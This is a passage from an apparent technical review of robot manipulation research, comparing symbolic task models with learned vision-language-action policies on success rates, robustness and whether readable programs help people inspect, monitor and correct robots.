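In a household test, a robot had to pick up a glass and put it in a sink. The optimiser adjusted 19 parameters to imitate a person who had done the task in virtual reality, and it succeeded with all four demonstrations. The person's hand had moved in curves, but the robot moved in straight lines because the program specified them. Alt then changed the grasping position manually, and the program worked at three new positions without further learning. This kind of correction is difficult in an end-to-end policy, although here the system's designer made it himself.

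A more flexible skill gives the optimiser more to adjust. One skill has a field called Path, which can hold a complete planned movement. The optimiser used it to plan 80 collision-free movements for placing a cup or a wine glass in a cupboard. But the field contains a long list of arm positions, which a person can view as a path on a screen but would be unlikely to correct point by point.

Even a neural network with adjustable inputs can count as a skill under Alt's definition. A program built from such skills would have readable step names, but its movements would be as opaque as those of any learned policy. The method therefore works with many kinds of program, though its benefits for human control depend on people already understanding how the skills behave.

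### When a language model writes the structure

In *Structured Policies for Efficient Knowledge-Guided Learning from Humans* (Zhu, 2026), a master's thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, a language model supplies the structure. A person teaches a simulated racing car by giving instructions, such as to slow down before a corner, and the language model turns them into a graph with named quantities, such as "curvature" and "speed target". Demonstrations then supply the numbers that the person could not easily state, such as how much to slow down.

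A structured policy has a set of features *V*, a set of operations *P*, the connections *E* between them and a weight for each connection. The features include what the system observes, the actions it can take and intermediate quantities. Each connection multiplies the value passing through it by its weight. Each action depends only on features that the instructions make relevant, so the policy has few weights to learn and is less likely to pick up an accidental pattern in the demonstrations, such as the colour of something beside the track.

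Alt needs a shadow program because the program that runs on the robot cannot be differentiated automatically. Zhu's graph is differentiable code, so people can read the same graph that is trained on demonstrations and selects the robot's actions. Zhu fits the weights to what a person did, whereas Alt optimises an objective and can therefore improve on the expert if that objective captures what matters.

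A readable graph can still mislead after training. Suppose the speed target is *a* times the distance to the next corner, and the gas pedal is *b* times the speed target minus *c* times the current speed. The demonstrations determine the product *ab*, but not *a* and *b* separately. If *ab* must be 6, then *a* = 2 with *b* = 3 produces the same driving as *a* = 1 with *b* = 6, but the "speed target" is twice as large when *a* = 2. Someone who reads it as a speed could be badly wrong. The developer can prevent this by holding *a* or *b* constant during training.

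Zhu reports that structured policies needed few demonstrations to learn two simulated control tasks, landing a spacecraft and racing a car, and were robust in both. In a further study, people without technical training taught policies through several rounds of instructions and demonstrations. The language model can describe the current structure to them in ordinary words, so they can ask for a different one. The structure is therefore easier to change than in Alt's system, but the tasks are much simpler than assembly, where the result depends on friction and contact.

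### An interface for the optimiser

Automatic optimisation replaces one kind of expertise with another. Someone has to plan the data collection, train the networks and choose the optimiser's settings, and Alt concedes that typical factory programmers have not learned to do this. He had to do a good deal of tuning himself. In the cupboard task, for example, he had to experiment to balance smooth movement, distance from obstacles and similarity to the demonstration.

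Alt and his colleagues therefore built a graphical interface. It guides the user through selecting the part of the program to optimise, checking the training data, training the shadow program and examining the optimised motion. Charts show the quality of the data and the optimised trajectories. The interface has a guided mode for people who are new to AI and an expert mode for more experienced users.

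In a survey that Alt calls preliminary and small-scale, people new to AI optimised a real gear assembly program with the interface, and they described the interface as useful and intuitive. He says firmer conclusions need a larger study. Such a study should also test whether users reject bad results, for instance from a shadow program trained on data from the wrong workpiece, because users who accept whatever the optimiser returns may find the interface convenient but do not control the program.

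### Errors in the predictive model

The optimiser returns parameters without testing them on the robot, so how good they are depends on how accurate the shadow program's predictions are. If the training data contain only slow searches, the prediction for a fast one may be badly wrong. Optimisation can make this worse, because it may select parameters that score well only because the prediction is wrong. It can also stop at a local optimum, where every small change makes the score worse although a very different set of parameters would be better.

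The shadow program can be useful without being very accurate. After fine-tuning, its predictions of whether a search would succeed were correct 72 percent of the time in a simulated version of the valve task. That can be enough to show which changes help on average, but a person who wants to know whether the next insertion will work needs something more reliable.

The shadow program in these tests also has no camera. Its weights store what it has learned about the workpiece, so a new workpiece or a repaired gripper can make its predictions outdated until it has new data. Alt describes later work by colleagues who added an image of the scene as an input, which helps if the change is visible.

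### Whether the reason for a value matters

Even when the optimiser works well, the program includes no reason for the resulting values. An engineer may see that PathIncrement has changed from 0.25 to 0.18 millimetres but be unable to tell from the program why 0.18 is better than 0.20.

Alt replies that only the program has to be explainable, not the method that produces it. He would prefer both, but considers it intractable to explain general planning and learning methods that produce complex programs. People may therefore have to audit the program again when it changes. Alt and colleagues say that no new certificate is needed while the optimiser stays within the certified range, but they had not yet evaluated their approach as a whole.

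The reply is convincing about the optimiser's calculations. Experts who tune a search by trial and error often cannot explain why one value works better than another either, and factories accept the result because they can test it. A long list of gradients would not help anyone decide whether a robot is safe. A user can also answer some useful questions with the shadow program, such as how the predicted search time would change if the spacing went back to 0.25, though the answer is only as accurate as the prediction.

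The argument is weaker when conditions change. A narrow search spiral may be right only because last month's circuit boards all came from one supplier. The program does not show this, so an engineer who reads and approves every line will not expect the search to fail when the supplier changes. To anticipate that failure, she needs to know which data the optimiser used and which objective it minimised. Both are far easier to understand than the optimisation itself, and a factory could store them next to each learned value.

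Auditing also becomes impractical if the optimiser changes the program after every run, as in the test with the moving hole, because someone would have to review 16 new search points for each circuit board. People can approve only the limits within which the points may move. The algorithm as Alt presents it does not enforce such limits, so another program would have to check each value before it reaches the robot. Within the limits, the robot's behaviour would still depend on values that no person has seen, even though they all appear in a readable program.

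## Does explicit structure make manipulation more successful?

Researchers can test the learning half of Alt's hypothesis by giving the same tasks to robots with and without explicit structure. Defenders of symbols expect the structure to help, at least in long tasks with strict rules. Few studies have made this comparison, and the most direct one used the Tower of Hanoi.

### The Tower of Hanoi comparison

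*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared π0 with a neurosymbolic system built using Lorang and colleagues' method. A simulated Franka arm played the game with coloured blocks on three marked areas. Both systems received images from the same two cameras and readings of the arm's position.

The team fine-tuned two versions of π0 on 300 script-generated episodes. Half of the episodes were complete three-block games, and half started from other legal arrangements. One version worked end to end, with "Play Towers of Hanoi" as its only command. The other received a series of short commands, such as one to pick up the blue block, from a plan that was always correct and as short as possible.

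The neurosymbolic system learned from 50 demonstrations of stacking a single block, none of which showed a complete game. An object detector located the blocks in the images, a classical planner found the sequence of moves, and diffusion policies carried them out.

| | π0, end to end | π0 with a correct plan | Neurosymbolic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
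| Four blocks | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Training energy | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |

Duggan and colleagues report 50 test episodes per task, although some of the figures cannot come from exactly 50 (95 percent would be 47.5 episodes). The four-block game was new to all three systems. The three-block game was in π0's training data, so its result of 34 percent is lower than one would expect.

Fine-tuning the end-to-end version took 40 hours on one graphics card, while training the neurosymbolic system took 34 minutes. The fine-tuning used 68.5 megajoules, about 80 times as much energy as the neurosymbolic training. That is about 19 kilowatt-hours, or a few dollars' worth of electricity. The energy used in operation may matter more to a factory. End-to-end π0 used 7.96 kilojoules to play a three-block game, while the neurosymbolic system used 0.83 kilojoules and needed no graphics card to run.

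### What single-move reliability explains

Duggan and colleagues attribute the neurosymbolic system's success to its explicit model of the task, but the system was already 12 percentage points better at single moves, which require no planning. Small differences per move grow over a long task, and three blocks need 7 moves while four need 15. If every move succeeded independently at the single-move rate, the systems would complete the following shares of games.

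| | π0 expected | π0 observed | Neurosymbolic expected | Neurosymbolic observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three blocks | 0.87⁷ = 38% | 34% | 0.99⁷ = 93% | 95% |
| Four blocks | 0.87¹⁵ = 12% | 0% | 0.99¹⁵ = 86% | 78% |

This calculation, which Duggan and colleagues do not make, predicts a gap of 55 points for three blocks, and the observed gap was 61. Most of the difference could therefore have arisen even if π0 had always chosen the correct next move. The team's observations support this reading, since π0 failed mainly because its movements were imprecise. It often detected a missed grasp, tried again and missed again.

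The four-block result needs another explanation. If π0 had a 12 percent chance of completing each game, it would fail 50 games in a row only about once in 700 such tests. π0 appeared to repeat the path it had learned for three blocks, which starts by moving the smallest block to the right. With four blocks, the shortest solution starts by moving that block to the middle. The explicit rules gave the neurosymbolic system an advantage here because its planner could work out a new sequence from the same operator.

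The assumption that moves fail independently also fits π0's three-block games poorly. Many games ended after exactly two moves, and nearly all that got further were completed. If failures were independent, about half of the games that got past the second move would have failed later. The third move is the first that requires the robot to pick up a block it put down itself, but Duggan and colleagues do not establish whether this caused the failures. The close match between 38 and 34 percent may be partly a coincidence.

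The neurosymbolic system's better single moves may also result from explicit structure, but in the inputs to its skills rather than in its planning. A detector supplies the skills with only the positions of the relevant objects relative to the gripper, whereas π0 has to find the blocks in the images while it moves. An engineer could connect the same detector to a learned policy without writing or learning any planning rules. The experiment does not separate the benefit of the detector from that of the planner.

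### A correct plan that did not help

π0 with a correct plan is the closest the study comes to adding symbolic structure to a general policy, and the addition made the robot worse. Single-move success was only 59.6 percent. At that rate, a robot would complete seven moves in a row about 3 percent of the time, so a score of zero is no surprise.

A planner cannot improve a robot whose skills do not follow the plan. In the four-block game, this version was correctly told to put the first block in the middle, but it carried the block to the right, as in the three-block game. It completed this step only when the block slipped out of the gripper while passing over the middle. π0.5 similarly ignored the requested object in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

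The result surprised Duggan and colleagues, because Black and colleagues had found that step-by-step commands helped π0 with long tasks. Duggan and colleagues suggest that each short command covered too many different movements for π0 to learn any of them precisely, while the end-to-end version partly memorised the whole game. The training software may also have contributed, because by default it converted absolute positions into relative movements, and the data already consisted of relative movements. The team kept this setting and says that switching it off did not change the overall trends, but gives no figures.

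The study's results may not generalise for other reasons too. π0 dates from 2024, and its successors are considerably better. People labelled the changes between scenes for the neurosymbolic system, which also used a detector trained for these blocks. Three of the four authors had developed the neurosymbolic method, and they fine-tuned the competing model themselves with its standard settings. All the tests were in simulation.

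The team also tested whether general models could supply the plan. Given the rules and images of the start and goal, GPT-5 produced an optimal plan in 84 percent of 50 attempts and an invalid one in the rest. Two small open models never produced a valid plan. Duggan and colleagues conclude that such models are unreliable planners, but an invalid plan does little harm if a program checks it against written rules before the robot moves. If GPT-5's errors were independent, retrying once after each rejected plan would leave fewer than 3 percent of tasks without a valid plan.

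Newer models may not need a complete plan. In Jia and colleagues' pyramid test, GPT-6 Astra did far better when it could choose each step after seeing the result of the last one than when it was limited to a program fixed in advance. Explicit structure can therefore reduce success if it stops the robot from adapting.

### Search without readable symbols

A physical robot has since solved the Tower of Hanoi by planning with states that nobody named. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Vector-Quantized World Model*, trained their system on short recordings of a robot moving pieces around, none of which showed a full solution. It works as follows:

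1. A pretrained network turns each camera image into a vector. A controller learns to move the robot from one recorded state to another that followed shortly afterwards.
2. A second network predicts what the controller's movements will lead to. The software uses it to estimate how many steps the controller needs to get from one state to another.
3. The software selects a small set of recorded states, such that the controller can reach at least one of them from anywhere in the recordings within a fixed number of steps.
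4. Another network learns which selected states can follow which. A search finds the shortest path to the goal, and the controller heads for each state on the path in turn.

The third step resembles Konidaris and colleagues' theory, in which the robot's skills determine the symbols. A state is useful for planning only if the controller can reach it. The software can plan about five minutes of movement in under a second.

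Xu and colleagues' system achieved 100 percent task progress on the physical puzzle, at least 95 percentage points more than the industrial models they tested. Those models succeeded only when their training data contained the solution, much as π0 could only replay the three-block game. This suggests that π0 lacked a way to search through possible sequences, and that such a search would not have required names for the things being searched. A system can therefore succeed without being readable. The rule about sizes appears nowhere in Xu and colleagues' system, which presumably avoids illegal moves because the recordings contain none.

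### Everyday tasks on real robots

The Tower of Hanoi suits planners unusually well because its rules are strict and simple. *Triplet2Track* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested explicit structure on more ordinary tasks. Its system describes each goal as a triplet, such as (red block, on, yellow block), and builds a graph of which triplets can change into which from videos of people doing the task. GPT-4o chooses the next goal only from the changes the graph allows. One network then predicts the paths that points on the objects should follow, and another turns these paths into arm movements. The system checks three times a second whether it has reached the goal.

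A real Franka arm balanced a scale by adding weights, stacked blocks in a given order and sorted objects into boxes. The team collected 30 robot demonstrations and 50 human videos per task. The system succeeded in an average of 74.8 percent of trials over seven conditions, some with new objects or deliberate disturbances. The next best system, SeeDo, averaged 30.4 percent.

SeeDo also uses explicit structure. A vision-language model writes a plan in words, and a program carries it out. The 44-point gap therefore shows that one kind of structure worked better than another. The comparison with a fine-tuned π0.5, whose seven scores average 19 percent, is the relevant one for end-to-end learning. But 30 demonstrations are very few for a general policy. Ordinary fine-tuning also cannot use the human videos, which lack recorded robot actions but show the objects and stacking orders missing from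 the robot demonstrations. The percentages suggest roughly a dozen trials or fewer per condition.

Removing parts of the system provides stronger evidence. On familiar versions of the tasks, the complete system succeeded 83.3 percent of the time at stacking and 78.6 percent at balancing the scale. Without the graph, those rates fell to 25 percent and zero. In sorting, where the order of steps matters less, removing the graph lowered success only from 84.6 to 57.1 percent. Without the network that predicts paths, the robot succeeded about 45 percent of the time in each of the three tasks. The explicit graph clearly helped, but so did the path-prediction network, which is learned and which a symbolic planner would not provide.

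In *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*, Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025) studied only the choice of steps. Their system, SCLPlan, uses a language model to propose each action and a program to check it against PDDL rules. If a precondition is not met, the program tries to add the steps that satisfy it, such as opening a cupboard before taking something out. A symbolic planner also keeps looking for a complete plan to reach the goal and takes over when it finds one.

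A four-legged Spot robot with an arm attempted ten tasks using each of four versions of a system. It completed all ten with the full system, seven with the language model and precondition checks, five with the language model alone and three with the symbolic planner alone. In one task that the symbolic planner failed, a person would hand over a bag only in exchange for a drink, and nobody had written operators for that negotiation.

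Each version attempted each task only once, so luck could have a large effect. With the checks added, the robot completed all five tasks that the language model had failed, but it failed three of the five it had previously completed. There is no obvious reason why the checks would make tasks like "Place the blue bag in the red container" harder, so the robot's hand-built skills, which Byrd and colleagues call brittle, may have failed at random.

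The larger tests in text and simulation are more informative about planning. In the text version of ALFWorld, GPT-4o completed 61.9 percent of 134 household tasks alone, 97.0 percent with the checks and 98.5 percent with the full system. For the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 35.1, 81.3 and 99.3 percent. The checks helped the weaker model more, so they may add less to today's stronger models.

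Byrd and colleagues also wrote 16 simulated tasks that required more improvisation, such as cooking an egg without a "cook" action. The symbolic planner almost never found a complete plan for these tasks. GPT-4o-mini completed only one task alone and 11 with the checks. Adding the planner to the checks reduced the total to 10, a negligible difference. Rules about individual actions can evidently be useful even where nobody can write a complete model of the task.

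### High scores without a planner

Policies without symbolic planners do very well on LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks mentioned earlier. Its 40 tasks are divided into four groups, one of them for longer tasks. In *S²-VLA*, Xie, Han and colleagues (2026) report an average success rate of 98.2 percent for a model with two billion parameters, and 96.4 percent on the long tasks. In their comparison, π0 reached 94.2 percent overall and 85.2 percent on the long tasks.

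The model keeps track of its progress without a list of steps. After each movement, a small network updates a vector that determines how much the policy relies on visual detail, the goal or its recent actions. Training adjusts the vector without labels for the stages of the task. The vector does a similar job to the pointer in NS-VLA, but people cannot read it.

These scores show that a robot can complete short sequences without a symbolic planner. They are weaker evidence about long ones, because even a "long" LIBERO task may only involve putting two items in a basket. That takes few steps, and either item can go first. A policy can score 98 percent on LIBERO and still be unable to work out a sequence of 15 moves it has never seen.

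### What happens when the scene changes

High scores on LIBERO can also come from memorising the scene. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered the tasks in seven ways and tested ten models. The table shows the success rates of two of these models.

| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| none | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| camera viewpoint | 15.8% | 59.7% |
| robot's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% |
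| wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% |
| lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| background | 78.5% | 92.4% |
| image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% |
| arrangement of objects | 70.4% | 77.1% |

OpenVLA-OFT seemed robust to rewording because it often ignored the instruction. When the team removed the instruction, the model did about as well as before on one group of tasks and failed much more often only on the long ones. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero because the robot usually carried on with the original task.

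Newer models succeed much more often in altered scenes. *DIVA* (2026) describes the full test, which has 10,030 variants and allows training only on the original tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports success rates of 87.8 percent on the altered tasks and 98.2 percent on the originals for a model that predicts both how the scene will change and what to do. π0.5 scored only 2.1 points lower than this model on the altered tasks. π0 had failed when the starting pose changed, but the ΔWAM model succeeded in 96.2 percent of those tasks. It succeeded in only 60.9 percent when the camera viewpoint changed. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a similar weakness in another model, ABot-M0, whose success rate fell from 96.75 percent on the original tasks to 80.03 percent on the altered ones. Its scores were lowest for changed starting poses and camera viewpoints.

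A symbolic plan does not directly address these weaknesses. Moving the camera changes how the policy must translate an image into a movement, but the steps of the task stay the same. One remedy is to add explicit structure that is geometric rather than symbolic. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) expresses each movement relative to a local frame of reference that it derives from its visual input, instead of one fixed in the room. It reached 69.7 percent with changed viewpoints and 66.0 percent with changed starting poses.

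NS-VLA is a more direct test, because Zhu and colleagues compared it with its own backbone. They report that, when trained on few demonstrations, NS-VLA had success rates of 76.5 percent on the original tasks and 51.8 percent on the altered ones, compared with 71.2 and 45.4 percent for the backbone. The alterations lowered NS-VLA's success rate by 24.7 points and the backbone's by 25.8. NS-VLA's plan and extra practice made it more successful overall but not much more robust to the alterations.

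Explicit structure seems more useful when a robot has to apply a known skill to a different object. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) trained policies to rotate a carrot and to move a banana backwards, then tested whether they could rotate the banana. The policies π0.5 and OTTER failed to transfer the skill, while the paper's own model transferred it reliably. That model processes the names of the skill and the object separately, and uses the object's name to produce a map of where the object is.

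All the policies received the same instruction, so the wording alone cannot explain the difference. Tsagkas and colleagues also kept the vision networks fixed during training and hid the camera's detailed view of the scene half the time, which discouraged the policy from associating a skill with one object's appearance. Their result supports separating "what to do" from "where to do it", but it does not require a planner.

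### Cloth, liquids and contact

Symbols should help least when success depends on a shape or force that changes continuously. Liu and colleagues list deformable objects as one limitation of Triplet2Track, because triplets describe them poorly.

Such tasks are still difficult for learned policies too. In *Motus*, Bi, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested a model that predicts future video frames together with the robot's actions and has no symbolic planner. Scores on real robots included partial credit for completed subtasks. On one two-armed robot, the model scored 92 percent at grinding coffee beans, compared with 8 percent for π0.5, and 62 percent at brewing coffee, compared with 0 percent. At folding a towel, it scored only 14.5 percent, compared with 4 percent for π0.5. On a second robot, it scored 39 percent at folding a towel, and π0.5 scored 27.5 percent. π0.7 has folded T-shirts far more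 successfully, but Physical Intelligence trained it on much more data.

Duggan and colleagues' Tower of Hanoi results with π0 are a weak guide to what learned policies in general can do with blocks. In simulation, Bi and colleagues' model stacked three blocks in 91 percent of trials in tidy scenes and 95 percent in varied ones, while π0.5, fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, succeeded in 15 and 16 percent. The improvement came from a different model and broader pretraining, without any symbolic rules.

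None of these studies compares a symbolic system with a learned policy on cloth tasks, so the view that symbols add nothing there is only inferred from the limits of the symbolic vocabulary. A planner might still help with a long laundry task by deciding which item to fold next, even if it contributed nothing to the folding itself.

Some recent systems divide the work in this way. *Harness VLA* (2026) gives the planner a fixed set of actions. Most are conventional movements, but one runs an unmodified vision-language-action model for short periods of grasping, inserting or opening drawers. *Cortex* (2026) uses 32 standard skills to connect a vision-language model that plans to a policy that moves the robot. It reports that the combination completed multi-stage chemistry experiments that were new to the system, and that fine-tuning the policy alone could not achieve this. The benefit again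 comes from sequencing skills, and a learned policy still handles the difficult contact.

### A comparison that would settle the question

A fairer experiment would vary the planner and the detector separately. Researchers could build four versions of one robot from the same current policy and demonstrations. A symbolic planner would choose each step in two versions, and the policy would do so in the other two. Within each pair, one version would receive object positions from a detector and the other would receive only camera images.

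The researchers would first report how often each version completes a single move and, if possible, train all four to the same success rate. At 99 percent per move, independent errors alone would reduce success to 93 percent with three blocks, 86 percent with four, and 73 percent with five, a task that takes 31 moves. A version that did much worse would probably be choosing wrong moves as well as dropping blocks. The researchers could confirm this by recording illegal moves separately from failed grasps. A fifth version, with unnamed states like those in Xu and colleagues' system, would show whether the robot benefits from symbols or only from search.

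Researchers should also test the same versions on a real robot, with one task that involves searching for a hole with a peg and another that involves folding a towel, and should move the camera in some trials. Operators should not know which version is running, as in the TRI LBM Team's study. Reliably distinguishing an 80 percent success rate from a 90 percent one would take about 200 trials per version and task. Duggan and colleagues reported 50 trials, and Byrd and colleagues ran 10 on their real robot.

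If the planner's advantage grew with the number of blocks even though single moves were equally reliable, explicit task structure would explain the improvement. If the advantage disappeared under the same condition, engineers who only wanted a higher success rate would do better to improve the skills.

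## Does a readable task model give people control of the robot?

A factory might accept a robot that succeeds slightly less often if its technicians could inspect, predict, correct and stop it. Defenders of symbolic task models expect a readable program to make this possible. It can do so only under three conditions:

1. The model describes what the robot will actually do.
2. The people who use the model understand it correctly.
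3. When they edit it, the robot's behaviour changes as they expect.

Suppose a behaviour tree contains the step "place gently", which runs a neural skill for setting a glass on a table. The engineer chose the name because no glass broke in the demonstrations, but she never measured the force. If the skill sometimes presses with 40 newtons, the label is wrong and the first condition fails. Even if tests show that the force stays below 5 newtons, a technician may take "gently" to mean "slowly" and reach under a fast-moving arm, so the second condition fails. Now suppose the engineer adds a force setting to the step, and the technician lowers it from 5 to 2. If training never linked that setting to the movement, the glass lands as hard as before. The third condition has already failed in an experiment where π0 received a correct plan for the Tower of Hanoi but carried the first block to the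 wrong place.

### What people notice in a readable program

Naming the parts of a robot program does help people find mistakes in it. Eiband (2024), in *Intuitive Robot Programming with Force-based Skills and Task Structures*, compared two displays of the same program. To make the program, a person guides the arm through a task by hand, and software divides the recording into segments. One display names each segment, for example "pick", "press" or "slide". The other shows the unnamed segments on a timeline and marks only where the gripper opens and closes.

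Six people used both displays to program a real arm to stamp a surface and glue on a part. Another 26, working remotely with one display each, judged whether a program would do the task they had seen in a video. Of those shown named steps, 84 percent recognised that a program would not achieve its goal, compared with 64 percent of those shown the timeline. The groups were small, so chance may account for part of the difference.

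The names also led people to correct the program. Most of the six had set objects down so firmly that the software recorded an extra "press" step. Half of the users removed this step when they saw its name, but nobody corrected it on the timeline. Participants reported 24 percent more trust in the robot with the named steps, although the display did not change how the robot ran the program. A wrong label such as "place gently" might therefore increase trust too.

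People do much worse when they have to judge everything a specification allows. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested 62 people on signal temporal logic, the notation for deadlines and order that Vision-TL-Action feeds into its network. Each participant saw 30 starting positions in a grid-based game of capture the flag, each with a specification for the blue team. For each one, they had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could meet it.

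Participants were right 45 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from choosing among the three answers at random. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between formulas, indented English text and decision trees. Most answers were correct when the specification was valid, but most were wrong when it permitted a loss, which is a large effect (Cohen's *d* = −1.12, or more than one standard deviation). Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Those with more experience in formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was only 0.28.

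For a supervisor who approves robot programs, the most dangerous mistake is missing a specification that permits harm. The game is an imperfect substitute for a factory, since a list of steps is easier to follow than a set of constraints on all possible plans. But the result undermines the assumption that people will understand a formal description just because it is short and every symbol has a meaning. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that called such specifications interpretable, and found no tests of this claim on anyone except the papers' own authors.

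An explanation in ordinary language may not solve the problem. In a preregistered trial outside robotics, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) found that explanations written by a language model did not help people apply a strategy that a logic-based program had learned.

### Understanding the graph but not the robot

A person can read a task graph correctly and still edit it in the wrong place. In a second study by Eiband, 21 people with technical backgrounds taught a robot arm to choose between two actions. In one task, an aluminium block could lie in one of two orientations, and the robot had to turn it if necessary. In the other, the robot had to put the block in a second place if the first was occupied. The participants knew the robot had no camera, so it could detect these differences only by gripping or touching something.

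With one method, participants watched the robot and marked the point in the graph where it should choose what to do next. In the first task, 13 of the 21 marked a point before the gripper had closed on the block. In the second, 16 marked a point before the robot could have felt the obstacle. Participants could see which situation the robot was in, but its sensor readings at that point were the same either way. Most of the resulting programs failed.

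With another method, the robot stopped and asked for a new demonstration when a sensor reading was unexpected. This produced the same kind of graph, but put the decision at a point where the robot could sense the difference. The robot succeeded significantly more often in both tasks (*p* < 0.001). The graph was equally readable with both methods, so readability cannot explain the higher success rate.

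Participants gave an average efficiency rating of 5.5 out of 7 to the method that usually failed. Five of them rated it again after watching the robot run their programs, and their ratings fell by an average of 1.8 points. Ratings that people give before seeing the result are therefore poor evidence of control.

*Symbolic representation of objects relative poses for robotic manipulation tasks* (Zappa, Vignali and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the order of steps to a planner. Ten people with no expertise in robot programming taught an arm to load a workpiece into a machine tool. The workpiece could lie in several poses, but the robot could load it from only one. Software turned each demonstrated skill into a PDDL operator.

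At first, only five participants divided the task into suitable skills. The others tended to treat "close the gripper" or "lift" as a complete skill. This is a natural way to describe the movement, but the software could not determine the workpiece's pose from the camera on the robot's hand once the gripper held it, so it could not update its facts after such a step. Eight participants later taught a set of skills that worked.

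Participants also had to repair two incomplete sets of skills, using a drawing of the poses with arrows for the skills the robot already had. In the first set, no path led to the loading pose, and eight participants found and taught a missing skill. In the second, the path was unnecessarily long, and seven shortened it. This is direct evidence that beginners can diagnose and correct a symbolic task model. But there was no comparison group, and the drawing showed the gap much more clearly than a real failure would. Participants also did not have to adjust the symbols, for example by choosing how finely to distinguish positions.

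Few studies measure control in this way. In *From Theory to Practice*, Jain, Long and colleagues (2025) generate a behaviour tree from a single demonstration and report a success rate of about 93 percent over seven tasks. People without robotics experience found the system easy to use and not mentally demanding in a pilot study, but this does not show whether they could predict a failure. Alt's survey about his optimisation interface has the same limitation. *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (Iovino, Förster and colleagues, 2024) found that the choice between the two did not affect the robot's behaviour, but that trees were easier to maintain as the task became more complex. None of these studies compares trees, graphs, spoken instructions and demonstrations with the same robot and the same kind of user.

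### Monitoring without full understanding

People can also stop a robot whose program they don't fully understand, if something warns them in time. A symbolic system can provide this warning by checking whether each step had its listed effects, which also shows the technician which fact is false and after which step. But the check normally runs only after the step, and a cracked glass would pass if the system has no predicate for cracks.

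Learned failure detectors can watch the whole movement without predicates. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, describe one that works in three stages:

1. A world model, which is a network that predicts how a scene will change, receives recent camera images and the policy's next chunk of actions. It produces a vector that represents the expected result.
2. A second network reads the sequence of these vectors and gives a failure score between 0 and 1.
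3. The software raises an alarm if the score is too high for that point in the task.

The detector needs only images and actions, so it also works when nobody has access to the policy's internal activity. Its training data consist of complete runs labelled "success" or "failure", and nobody has to mark when a failure began. At time *t*, the alarm threshold is

*δₜ* = *μₜ* + *qσₜ*

Here *μₜ* is the average score of successful runs at that time, and *σₜ* measures how much their scores vary. The developers set *q* using successful runs kept out of training, so that only a chosen share of successful runs should cause a false alarm.

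Zhang and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raised no alarm. Guessing would score 0.50. The last column below is calculated from their figures, assuming that false alarms occurred exactly at the target rate.

| Simulated tasks | Average steps | Foresight | Best other detector | Target for false alarms | Failures detected |
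|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 2% | 90% |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 2% | 62% |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 20% | 76% |

Foresight did better than the other detectors on all three sets, but on the longer tasks it would still miss between a quarter and two fifths of the failures. Zhang and colleagues chose the false-alarm targets that gave the best balanced accuracy in cross-validation, which may make the results look slightly too good.

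Even a low rate of false alarms can be a burden when failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails in 10 of 1,000 runs. A detector that catches 90 percent of failures and has a 2 percent false-alarm rate would raise 9 correct alarms and about 20 false ones. Operators who find nothing wrong about two times out of three may start to ignore the alarms.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on real robots, a failed run received a higher peak score than a successful one 79% to 93% of the time, depending on which of four policies was used. A detector trained on a policy called ACT did little better than chance when it monitored another policy, π0.5, with a balanced accuracy of 0.52. They suggest that π0.5 sometimes recovers from a missed grasp, which a detector trained on ACT may misclassify as failure. A factory that replaced its policy might therefore have to retrain the detector as well.

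These measures count an alarm as correct even if it comes too late to prevent damage. They also define failure as not completing the task. If the robot puts the glass in the right place but traps someone's finger under it, the run would count as a success, and the detector would learn from that label.

Some systems combine both kinds of monitoring. Jain and colleagues give a neural detector the current state of the behaviour tree along with the sensor readings. When the readings differ too much from those of normal runs, the system stops the robot and shows the operator which part of the tree was active. They tested the system on misplaced objects and tool collisions in a single pick-and-place task.

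Another option is to show people what the policy is about to do. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), five students saw the policy's predicted path on a screen and took over when it looked unsafe or differed from what they wanted. A person can judge the path without knowing why the policy chose it, but only as far ahead as the prediction reaches.

A monitor can also become less sensitive when someone edits the program. In one of Eiband's experiments, a robot stopped because a box was lighter than expected. The user indicated that weight did not matter, and the software widened the range of forces it accepted during that action. This worked as intended for boxes, but presumably also made the monitor slower to detect the arm pressing against something else. A person who reads the edit as "ignore the weight" would not expect that.

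### What a proof can cover

When a program combines symbols with learned skills, software can prove properties of the symbolic part, such as that the robot will never start "pour" before "place cup" or that no plan includes a forbidden state.

Each proof depends on assumptions about the learned part. A typical assumption is that if "place gently" starts while the robot is holding the glass, it ends with the glass on the table. With an assumption like this for every skill, a checker can prove that the plan reaches its goal. But it cannot prove the assumption itself, which depends on how the network responds to every possible camera image, on friction and on the shape of the glass. Alt and colleagues pointed out that formal verification works only for small neural networks.

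Even with a proof that no plan puts the small block in the middle, the block could still end up there, because the skill could drop it while moving it to the right.

Conventional software around the network can provide stronger guarantees. If a controller reduces every commanded speed to at most 0.25 metres per second, an engineer can calculate how far the arm travels after a stop signal without knowing anything about the weights. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, the distance is

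0.25 · 0.1 + 0.25² / (2 · 2.5) = 0.0375 metres

or just under 4 centimetres. This holds as long as the controller, brakes and sensors work as specified. The engineer can prove where the arm cannot go and how fast it cannot move, but not that it will do anything useful within those limits.

### Safety without readability

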